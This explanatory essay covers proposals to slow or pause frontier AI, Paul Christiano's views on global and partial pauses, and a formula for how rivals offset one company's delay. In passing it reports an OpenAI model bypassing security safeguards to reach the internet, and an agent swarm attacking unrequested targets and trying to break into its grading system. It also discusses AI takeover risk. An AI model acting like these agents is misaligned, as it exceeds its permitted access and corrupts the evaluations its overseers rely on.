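# Whether AI progress can be slowed, and whether a partial slowdown delays advanced AI

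## What slowing AI means, and who would be slowed

Slowing AI means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. A company that starts training its next large model six weeks late has perhaps slowed AI a little, while two governments that forbade all such training for ten years would slow it a great deal. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, politicians and eventually the AI companies themselves have proposed both small and large slowdowns.

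The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that train them. A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the rate of progress at the frontier. Companies also call this *pacing*, usually adding that they do not mean a halt. A *pause* is the extreme case, a complete, temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a given size.

Few organisations would have to slow down. Early in 2025, in the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, the chief executive of Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) listed those able to train frontier models as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, perhaps Meta and xAI, and now maybe DeepSeek, a Chinese newcomer. All but DeepSeek are American. By September 2026 the essayist Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that Anthropic and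 OpenAI had pulled ahead of the rest.

### What moves the frontier

The largest input to an AI model is computation, and the amount used to make the model is called *training compute*. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the scaling laws, a pattern the industry has bet on: as developers add compute and training tasks, models improve predictably at nearly every mental skill researchers can measure. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips in one data center to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. That is an outsider's estimate, but even half that many chips would require a large data center.

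A slowdown can target compute because chips are physical objects with few makers. One Dutch company builds all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips, and one German company makes the precision mirrors inside them, as Fithian pointed out in the same interview. Governments can restrict the production or sale of chips, or the building of the data centers that house them.

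*Algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in methods that give the same capability for less compute, is harder to hold back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of a given quality of model falls roughly fourfold a year, while companies spend more in total because smarter models are worth so much to them. If that rate held, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after. A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow a more capable model each year.

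In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander expected a short ban on big training runs to slow algorithmic work only very slightly, by leaving researchers fewer large models to test new methods on. Researchers could slow this work more directly by not publishing their ideas. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

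Models also need data, which includes text and other material to learn from and practice tasks that can be graded. Limits on data would mostly hit followers. A developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Amodei has backed measures against unauthorised distillation as part of keeping China behind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

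Staff and money are the inputs a company controls most directly. When Anthropic delayed a model in November 2026, it moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to work on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than a hundred others, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before announcing the delay, so a shortage of funds is very unlikely to have been the reason. A general fall in funding would slow the whole field, and Grace counts that as slowing AI too.

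AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. A slowdown could now also restrict this use of AI. Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that, under an experimental rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

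### Whether it can happen, whether it delays anything, whether the delay helps

Everyone in the debate that Alexander reviewed thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was achievable, and whether it would make things better or worse. Some of this confusion comes from treating separate questions as one.

One question is whether anyone can bring about a slowdown. A company can postpone its own training run at any time, but a worldwide limit needs the cooperation of at least the US and Chinese governments.

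Another question is whether the slowdown would move the *timeline*, the expected date at which AI anywhere reaches a stated level of capability. Suppose company A would reach some level in January 2028 and company B in May. A's *lead*, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, is four months. If A stops for six months and then resumes at its old speed, it gets there in July, but B still gets there in May, so the timeline moves by only four months. This is *replacement by rivals*, progress by other developers that makes up for what the slowed one leaves undone. A may also arrive before July, because unused chips and ideas pile up during a pause, and this *overhang* allows a fast jump when the pause ends. If the jump gets A there in April, the *net delay*, which is what remains of the delay after replacement by rivals and catching up, is three months rather than six. These figures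 are invented, and most of the dispute about narrow slowdowns is over how much replacement by rivals and catching up would actually shorten the delay.

Even a real delay can do little good if safety researchers have nothing worth studying while it lasts. Alexander notes that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on. On that view, a six-month delay just before dangerous AI arrives is more useful than a six-month delay several years earlier.

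Companies could have fully complied with the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 without delaying advanced AI at all. According to Alexander, most people expected them to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. A temporary delay still matters, though, and the useful thing to know is how long it would last. Grace had already complained that people overlook this when they reason that if nobody can stall AI forever, the delay is as good as zero.

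### From one company to the whole world

Slowdowns differ in how many developers they bind and how much work they stop. A *partial slowdown* binds only some developers, for example a single company or those in one country. It is *unilateral* if that company or country adopts it regardless of what others do. In a *coordinated* slowdown, several developers or countries act together, each relying on the others to comply.

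Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was small on both scales. The company postponed its next model's pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, but continued smaller experiments. OpenAI stopped more in September, when it paused much of its training and evaluation after a model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. No company has stopped completely, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would do so if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

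One proposal for a single country is the moratorium on data centers that US senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025 (Transformer, *The unseen acceleration*, 2025). It would restrict compute but not research on methods. In September 2026, Amodei made a wider proposal, that frontier companies across the democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress.

Proposals for a worldwide slowdown range from a pause of several months to a ban with no set end date. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to pause for at least six months. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a halt of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models well but are practically useless for training. The plan assumes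 that both the United States and China join. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the institute lists with 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

How a slowdown ends matters, as does how far it reaches. A six-month pause ends on a set date. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has suggested checkpoints instead. A model that reached a set level of capability would go no further until its developer produced evidence of specific safety properties. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which uses a lead over competitors to work on safety. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly less than two years. He concedes that nobody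 may know how close the danger is or how long the lead is.

When several parties slow down together, each needs a reason to believe that the others are slowing down too. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to slow down only if named rivals do the same. *Verification* is checking that another party is keeping to an agreed limit. The ten-year plan depends on both, because Fithian and his colleagues assume that each government wants to pause only if it can confirm that the other is pausing.

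### From an open letter to the companies themselves

In her December 2022 essay, Grace reported that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing it. They expected careful developers to fall behind reckless ones, global coordination seemed hopeless, and safety researchers did not want to antagonise their friends at AI companies. Grace replied that restraint with valuable technologies is common, citing human cloning, nuclear energy and strep A vaccines, which went decades without human trials. She did not claim to know that slowing AI was right, but argued that people should consider it before dismissing it.

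The idea reached the newspapers three months later, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to oversee.

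The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. The Decoder reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

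No frontier company paused. The letter was not binding, the institute had not set out how anyone would verify a halt, and no government was likely to pass a moratorium within six months. The proposed pause also had less support than the signatures suggest. Alexander reports that the organisers of the later debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. He describes the letter as a compromise between several positions, and says people signed it to support one or another of them.

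In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still favoured limited rules until stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" appeared, though he thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei rejects the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology", and interprets him as believing that others would go ahead regardless.

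Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. He wrote that the idea had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compared studying their alignment risks to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could, if spent on alignment, greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

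Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

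Not everyone accepts his stated reasons as the real ones. Alberto found that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, while others complained that pacing was nowhere near enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal. President Trump rejected it, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

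Amodei still wants a slowdown, not a general pause. In November 2026 he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster competitors.

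## Paul Christiano's case for a global pause and his doubts about narrower ones

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a worldwide pause on frontier AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that a pause confined to the West might not. At OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to 2021, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and it made ChatGPT possible. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to his official NIST biography, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit side, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company.

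In his 2023 posts, Christiano expected much less from narrow pauses than from a global one, for reasons he only partly explained. He still wanted governments to adopt some slowdowns within their own countries. He did not go as far as claiming that only a coordinated global slowdown would help, or that slowing a single company is neutral.

### The pause he thought would work

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) described a long-lasting, effectively enforced global pause that would also stop the development and production of some types of computing hardware. He wrote that if the world were united in wanting to minimise catastrophic risk, such a pause could reduce it "significantly further" than the company policies he was then promoting. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to stop at once until developers were better prepared.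 In his view, they did not understand superhuman systems well enough to release them without considerable risk, and their security was too weak even to train such systems safely.

Christiano did not expect a global pause without much clearer evidence of serious risk, because the world was not united and a pause would have other significant costs. He also judged the risk in 2023 low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue developing AI if it had a good enough plan for noticing and responding to rising risk.

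Christiano said that a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with chip production continuing, would have "more ambiguous" effects. It could do harm by moving AI development to places with laxer rules, and by letting developers catch up faster after the pause because they would have more hardware. His preferred pause deals with both problems because it would be global and would also halt chip production. He gave no separate reason for wanting it to be long, but developers can easily wait out a short pause, as the six-month proposal of 2023 showed.

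Christiano applied the word "ambiguous" to one particular design, and it is a much weaker word than "useless". He went on to write that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting domestic policies that would often slow or temporarily pause AI in practice. A government could require developers to add protective measures before training anything larger than existing models, and some of those measures, such as much better information security, might take a long time. Or it could limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grows (effective compute counts better methods as well as more calculation), to give society more time to adapt and fewer surprises.

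These policies would also bind only one country's developers. Christiano did not say why they should do better than a Western pause, but a reasonable guess is that they produce lasting improvements, while a pause only provides time that someone still has to use well. For example, a developer that must secure its models before training larger ones ends the delay with better security, even if a foreign rival has caught up in the meantime.

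### A day now against half a day later

Earlier in 2023, Christiano had written twice about catching up. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his work at OpenAI against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful and profitable. He argued in part that holding RLHF back would have gained little, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake.

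He thought the same of slowing the growth of training runs, because spending would later grow faster from a lower starting point. He would much rather the first transformative AI (AI that remakes society) cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a company already spending $10 billion has less room to multiply its spending quickly. Overall, he expected such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

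In July he estimated the size of this effect in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). The post deals with language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. He guessed that if someone sped up AI by one day by improving these agents, later progress would be delayed by half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days.

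He also thought that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful would probably be twice as good for technical safety work as a day in 2023, and in many cases much better. If slowing AI is the mirror image of speeding it up, a one-day slowdown in 2023 gains one day but loses half a day later, when time is worth twice as much. The timeline is then half a day longer, with no net benefit to safety. If later catch-up erases none of the delay, the whole day is a gain. If it erases 0.9 days, the loss is worth 1.8 of the earlier days and the slowdown does harm. Reasonable people could pick any of these figures, and Christiano offered his own only as guesses.

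The word "neutral" comes from this post, in a heading about *speeding up* language-model agents. He thought speeding them up was neutral or perhaps positive, partly because he considered agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He wrote only that he felt a similar ambivalence towards "many forms" of pauses, and he did not discuss slowing one company. In a footnote, he called speeding up AI at that point negative in expectation, because society was now working much harder to understand AI and adapt to it, and was already on course to scale up distressingly quickly. That suggests slowing AI down would have been good on balance, though perhaps only slightly.

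Another footnote helps to explain why Christiano wanted the pause to include hardware. Speeding up everything by one day must bring the timeline forward by exactly one day, so if the effect of speeding up some kinds of progress shrinks over time, the effect of speeding up others must grow. Christiano put software and spending specific to machine learning in the first group, and the quantity and quality of chips firmly in the second. By the same reasoning, a delay in software shrinks over time while a delay in chips grows. Postponing a training run mostly causes the kind of delay that shrinks.

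A commenter on the October post rejected the hardware argument, saying that large training runs attract investment in chip production, so fewer runs should mean fewer chips. The commenter added that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical case of a hardware overhang. The first point is a serious objection because Christiano's worry about a Western pause assumes that chip makers keep expanding while some of their biggest customers have stopped training large models.

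### The argument, premise by premise

Christiano never set out a full argument against narrow slowdowns. The following is a reconstruction from his posts:

1. When one developer slows down, others do much of the work it leaves undone.
2. Developers later make up part of any delay.
3. The developers who slow down are the more cautious ones, so a slowdown helps the less cautious.
4. Time is worth more when AI systems are closer to being dangerous.

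If all four hold, a slowdown by one company or country gains little useful time and may put a worse developer in the lead. A global pause that covers hardware avoids most of these problems.

Christiano's evidence that rivals would do the work if one developer didn't comes mostly from the history of particular AI techniques. He wrote that it became "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would develop RLHF. In a comment under the RLHF post, he argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would pretty obviously have done RLHF or something equally good without him. In July he noted that people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

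One critic strongly disagreed with the RLHF post, saying that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT no other company working on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which had much of the same staff. (The two models came out about two and a half years apart, which makes his point stronger.) He estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI progress as roughly $10 billion of extra research investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had such an effect because people had not realised how good language models already were, and that they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

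Even on Christiano's account, others only partly replace the work of a developer who stops. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. If one researcher can move the timeline by days, a company with hundreds of researchers and a large share of the world's best chips can presumably move it by more. Researchers can investigate how much more by checking what rivals do when a company stops.

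The premise about making up lost time is also a factual claim. Researchers could compare spending and progress before and after a pause, although they would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Christiano wrote least about who gets slowed. He mentioned laxer jurisdictions and doubted that every company would adopt voluntary commitments, but he did not write that a company that slows down gives the lead to a more reckless one. That claim is an inference, though it can be partly tested against the record of which companies have paused and which were next in line. Deciding whether the next in line was less careful takes more judgement, and a company's opinion of its rivals is not good evidence.

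The value of later time is the hardest premise to test, because any overall estimate of how much it is worth relative to earlier time is a judgement. Researchers can, however, test whether alignment work goes faster with stronger models, as Christiano and Alexander both expected. Christiano also thought that policy depends heavily on what AI can do, and that a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier.

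### Scaling policies first, then regulation

Since he did not expect a global pause, Christiano spent much of 2023 promoting responsible scaling policies (RSPs). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's statement of what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying AI systems or scaling them up. Under an RSP, a company pauses if its models pass a stated limit before its safeguards are ready, rather than on a set date. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, grew out of an evaluation project that Christiano had started.

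Anthropic's policy was his main example. It named the test results that would put a model at a level called ASL-3. At that level, the company would aim to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state groups could steal the model, and expensive even for states to do so. Before scaling past ASL-3, Anthropic had to publish a definition of the next level and tests for it, both approved by its board. Christiano was well over 90% confident that a model would reach the ASL-3 threshold before an irreversible catastrophe. He was less happy with the tests, which he called extremely rough, and with the board's ability to change the policy without effective independent oversight. Nobody had yet worked out the audits that would let outsiders trust the company's security.

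A company that stops under its own policy is still slowing down unilaterally, and rivals can overtake it. Christiano answered that voluntary policies were a first stage. Once companies had written down what they would do, outsiders could judge whether it was enough and push for more, and governments could base rules on it. He did not think the policies could replace regulation, because he did not expect universal adoption or adequate oversight. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

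Christiano claimed that very good scaling policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. A commenter on the post called this "wild" because he expected such policies to produce a pause of a few years at most. Christiano replied that he was assuming international regulation, export controls on countries that refused to join, and standards that would catch more than 90% of unsafe systems. He was prepared to see a $10 trillion industry stopped for years if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult.

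The tenfold figure therefore applies to something close to a worldwide pause with a trigger, and is not evidence of what one company's policy can do. Christiano thought such a pause would still take significantly less political will than an immediate global moratorium, but said this was open to debate.

The same critic had forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. He became less sceptical of the tenfold claim after another commenter suggested that regulation can have very large effects, citing a rate of fatal workplace accidents about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States. In March 2026 he also withdrew the treaty forecast. All the figures on both sides are intuitions, but they show that part of the dispute was about how hard alignment is, since a few extra years would help little if the problem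 needs decades.

### Did the middle position weaken the case for a stop?

Leahy and Gabe, who campaigned for development to stop, sharply criticised this approach in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks), but publicly promoted scaling policies because a stop seemed out of reach. They called this lying because it predictably led others to believe something false. They said it also made campaigning harder, because people told campaigners that they were a minority even within AI safety and that there was evidently an acceptable way to continue. They called Christiano's silence "the loudest silence" of all, and said anyone could prove them wrong by stating the belief publicly.

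Christiano replied with a link to his post on scaling policies, which already contained nearly the sentence Leahy and Gabe were asking for, that pausing immediately would be the safest action in an ideal world. He had written the post the week before because several people had asked for his views. He wrote that he did not think he had ever hidden them, and that he often pointed out that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult.

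The accusation of lying therefore fails in his case. Backing a second-best policy is not dishonest in itself, either. A commenter replying to Leahy and Gabe compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because that can pass, which is fine as long as the campaigner does not hide the preference for $20. Another commenter objected that "a pause" is too vague to demand a position on. He thought pausing hardware would be very useful but pausing only large training runs might not be, so the real request was for chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down.

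The complaint about strategy is harder to dismiss. A politician who hears that the leading companies have responsible scaling policies may well conclude that someone is already managing the risk. Christiano himself worried that the word "responsible" could create a false sense of security, and wrote that it is reasonable not to call private companies "responsible" if they cause a 1% risk of extinction.

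One commenter on Christiano's post proposed that every scaling policy and regulatory proposal mention that a well-designed global pause would be better if it were achievable. Another thought that pressing scientists to endorse the most extreme remedy had damaged other causes, such as climate change. Neither had much evidence. But stating both the ideal and the compromise takes little effort, and Christiano's post does so. Someone who knew only the phrase "responsible scaling" would not have guessed that Christiano, one of its main advocates, thought stopping was the safest option.

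### What he has said in 2026

After 2023 Christiano published little until the autumn of 2026, and by then he thought the danger was much closer. In his 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of very advanced AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes him as adding that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

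The main reason he gave was recursive self-improvement. If AI systems took over AI research completely, he wrote, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He was very unsure when this would happen, giving a range of several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*. In October he told reporters there was a real chance that within six to 18 months AI systems would be very hard to defeat if they turned against people, BetaKit reported in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

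In November Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. In the summary by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The summary also contains his plainest call for a slowdown. He thinks "we should probably slow down now", until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. The summary presents this call in general terms and lists international coordination, transparency and shared safety standards as work to begin immediately.

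This position is more consistent with his 2023 view than it looks. He was wary then of gaining time early if that meant losing time close to dangerous AI. If dangerous AI may now be a year away, time gained today is already close to it, so the same reasoning favours slowing down. He has also given the slowdown a specific purpose, which is to make a bigger one possible.

The kind of work he wants to restrict also seems to have changed. In 2023 he wrote about training runs and chips, but thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as wanting to pause frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. That makes sense if automated research is the main danger, though algorithms are harder to restrict than chips.

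In the interview that thezvi describes, Christiano also raised a problem that his 2023 posts did not connect with pauses. He fears that slowing down in the middle of a rapid acceleration would be "very costly and painful", in part because frontier companies have weak security. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he said, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. A rival could then continue from where the cautious company had stopped.

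## How far rivals make up for a company that stops

When a company pauses, its rivals have to catch up through their own work, which takes time, unless its best model leaks. How much the pause delays advanced AI therefore depends mainly on how far behind the rivals are. It also depends on how much they relied on the company's work and what they learn from it.

### The first to arrive sets the date

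The date a capability arrives depends on which developer reaches it first. Suppose three companies would reach some level of capability in January, April and June. If the April or June company stops for six months, the capability still arrives in January. If the January company stops for six months, it would not get there until July, so the April company gets there first and the capability arrives three months late.

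A follower's pause therefore does not directly delay the timeline, though it can make a later pause by the leader more useful. If the April company gave up altogether, the leader would be five months ahead of its nearest rival instead of three, so a pause by the leader could delay the timeline by up to five months.

A leader's pause moves the date by at most its lead, unless rivals depended on its work. They may have been reading its papers or training on its models' answers, in which case they slow down too when it stops. On the other hand, they may gain some of its customers, staff and chips. A simple formula combines these effects. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

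shift = min(d, L + s·d − c), and never below zero

Here d is the length of the pause in months, L is the leader's lead in months, s is the share of rivals' progress that depended on the paused company, and c is the number of months rivals gain from its customers, staff and chips. The formula measures delay from the date the leader would have reached advanced AI without the pause. The leader now arrives d months after that date. Its nearest rival would have arrived L months after it, but loses s·d months of progress and gains c, so it arrives after L + s·d − c months. Advanced AI arrives on the earlier of these two dates.

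If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival (L = 3) pauses for six weeks (d = 1.5), and s and c are both zero, it still reaches advanced AI first, so the pause delays advanced AI by the full 1.5 months. If the leader instead stops for six months (d = 6), rivals owed 30% of their progress to it (s = 0.3), and they gain one month at its expense (c = 1), the nearest rival arrives 3 + 1.8 − 1 = 3.8 months after the original date. This is well before the leader, so the delay is 3.8 months. If the two companies had been level (L = 0), the same six-month pause would have delayed advanced AI by only 0.8 months.

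The early months of a leader's pause delay AI more than the later ones. With L = 3, s = 0.3 and c = 1, the leader stays ahead if it stops for less than (L − c)/(1 − s) months, or about 2.9. Up to that point, each month of pausing delays AI by a month. After that, the rival is ahead, and each further month delays AI by only 0.3 months, because the rival no longer gets help from the leader. A six-month pause would delay AI by 3.8 months in total, and a year-long pause by 5.6 months.

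The formula assumes that the leader resumes at its old speed, so it leaves out any catching up after the pause. It also sets the minimum delay at zero, though a pause could bring advanced AI forward if it saved a rival more time than the leader's lead. That would require a short lead and a large transfer of staff or chips, so it is probably rare.

Even a company with no lead delays the timeline by 0.8 months by stopping in this example. People who argue that someone else will just do the work tend to treat such a delay as zero. Grace guessed that people who think about AI risk habitually treat any force that isn't zero as arbitrarily strong. By that reasoning, a regulation that fails to stop every dangerous project is worthless, and no finite penalty for building dangerous AI can compete with the profits. She admitted that this diagnosis might be unfair. She replied that things in the real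 world "often come down to actual finite quantities", and that also applies to how far rivals replace a company that stops.

Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming first noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. A delay like that is much less likely in frontier AI, because several rich companies are already doing nearly the same work. The penicillin example is a good reason to measure how quickly rivals step in, but a poor basis for predicting how quickly AI companies would do so.

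### How long the leads are

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated on 30 November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Amodei gave these figures to explain why a six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice, and shorter leads make that sacrifice look bigger. The figures are also rough upper limits. Still, he knows more than outsiders about at least one of the companies, and he had said something similar before. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had likely given up a significant chunk of "a several-month model lead".

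If a typical lead of "a few months" means three, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks used up about half of it. If Anthropic had a lead of that size and rivals gained little from the delay, the delay could have pushed the timeline back by nearly its full length. If Anthropic was in second place, the delay had no direct effect on the timeline. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, so the effective delay was somewhat shorter than the announced one.

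A company may not know whether it is ahead of its rivals or behind them. Suppose it has an even chance of being three months ahead or three months behind. If s and c are zero, a six-week pause delays the timeline by six weeks if the company is ahead and not at all if it is behind, so the average delay is three weeks.

The models on sale are a poor guide to who is ahead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than anything the public can use, and run them with vastly more compute. Comparing public releases would still give the right gap if every company held its models back for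 the same time, but if the leader holds them back longer than its rivals do, its lead looks shorter than it is.

If a single American company stops, its nearest rival is probably another American company a few months behind, and that rival's progress then determines when advanced AI arrives. The 6-to-12-month lead over China becomes relevant only if the other American companies stop as well.

Even then, the lead is short compared with the slowdown some people want. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". On Amodei's figures, with s and c at zero, a five-year American pause would move the timeline by at most a year.

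RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, believes that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder. He gives no measurements.

### What rivals lose and what they pick up

Distillation is the clearest case of a rival depending on the leader's work. It can bring a follower close to the leader cheaply, but the follower will struggle to overtake the leader by that method alone. For a follower that relies on distillation, s is close to 1, because if the leader stops improving its models, the follower soon has little left to copy and the pause delays both.

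Measures against distillation therefore lengthen L, because followers fall further behind, and lower s, because whatever progress followers still make is their own. It also matters what the leader stops. If a company postpones training but keeps selling its existing models, copiers can still use those models and lose nothing at first. The company also can't take back a model whose weights it has already published.

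American rivals depend on each other mostly for methods and ideas, and outsiders can see very little of this. Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive.

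If McCandlish is right, at least some rivals do not yet have these methods. They would lose nothing if Anthropic stopped, because they do not depend on methods they have never learned, so s is small for this kind of knowledge. But they would have to discover the methods themselves, which makes Anthropic's lead harder to close. His worry about a roadmap is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals would promptly do whatever Anthropic left undone.

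The share s also probably falls as a pause goes on, because a rival without the leader's ideas will start to find some of its own. Christiano noted, for example, that several people discovered chain of thought independently within two months. Holding s at 0.3 may be reasonable for a six-month pause, but over five years it would mean rivals lose 18 months of progress, which seems far too much.

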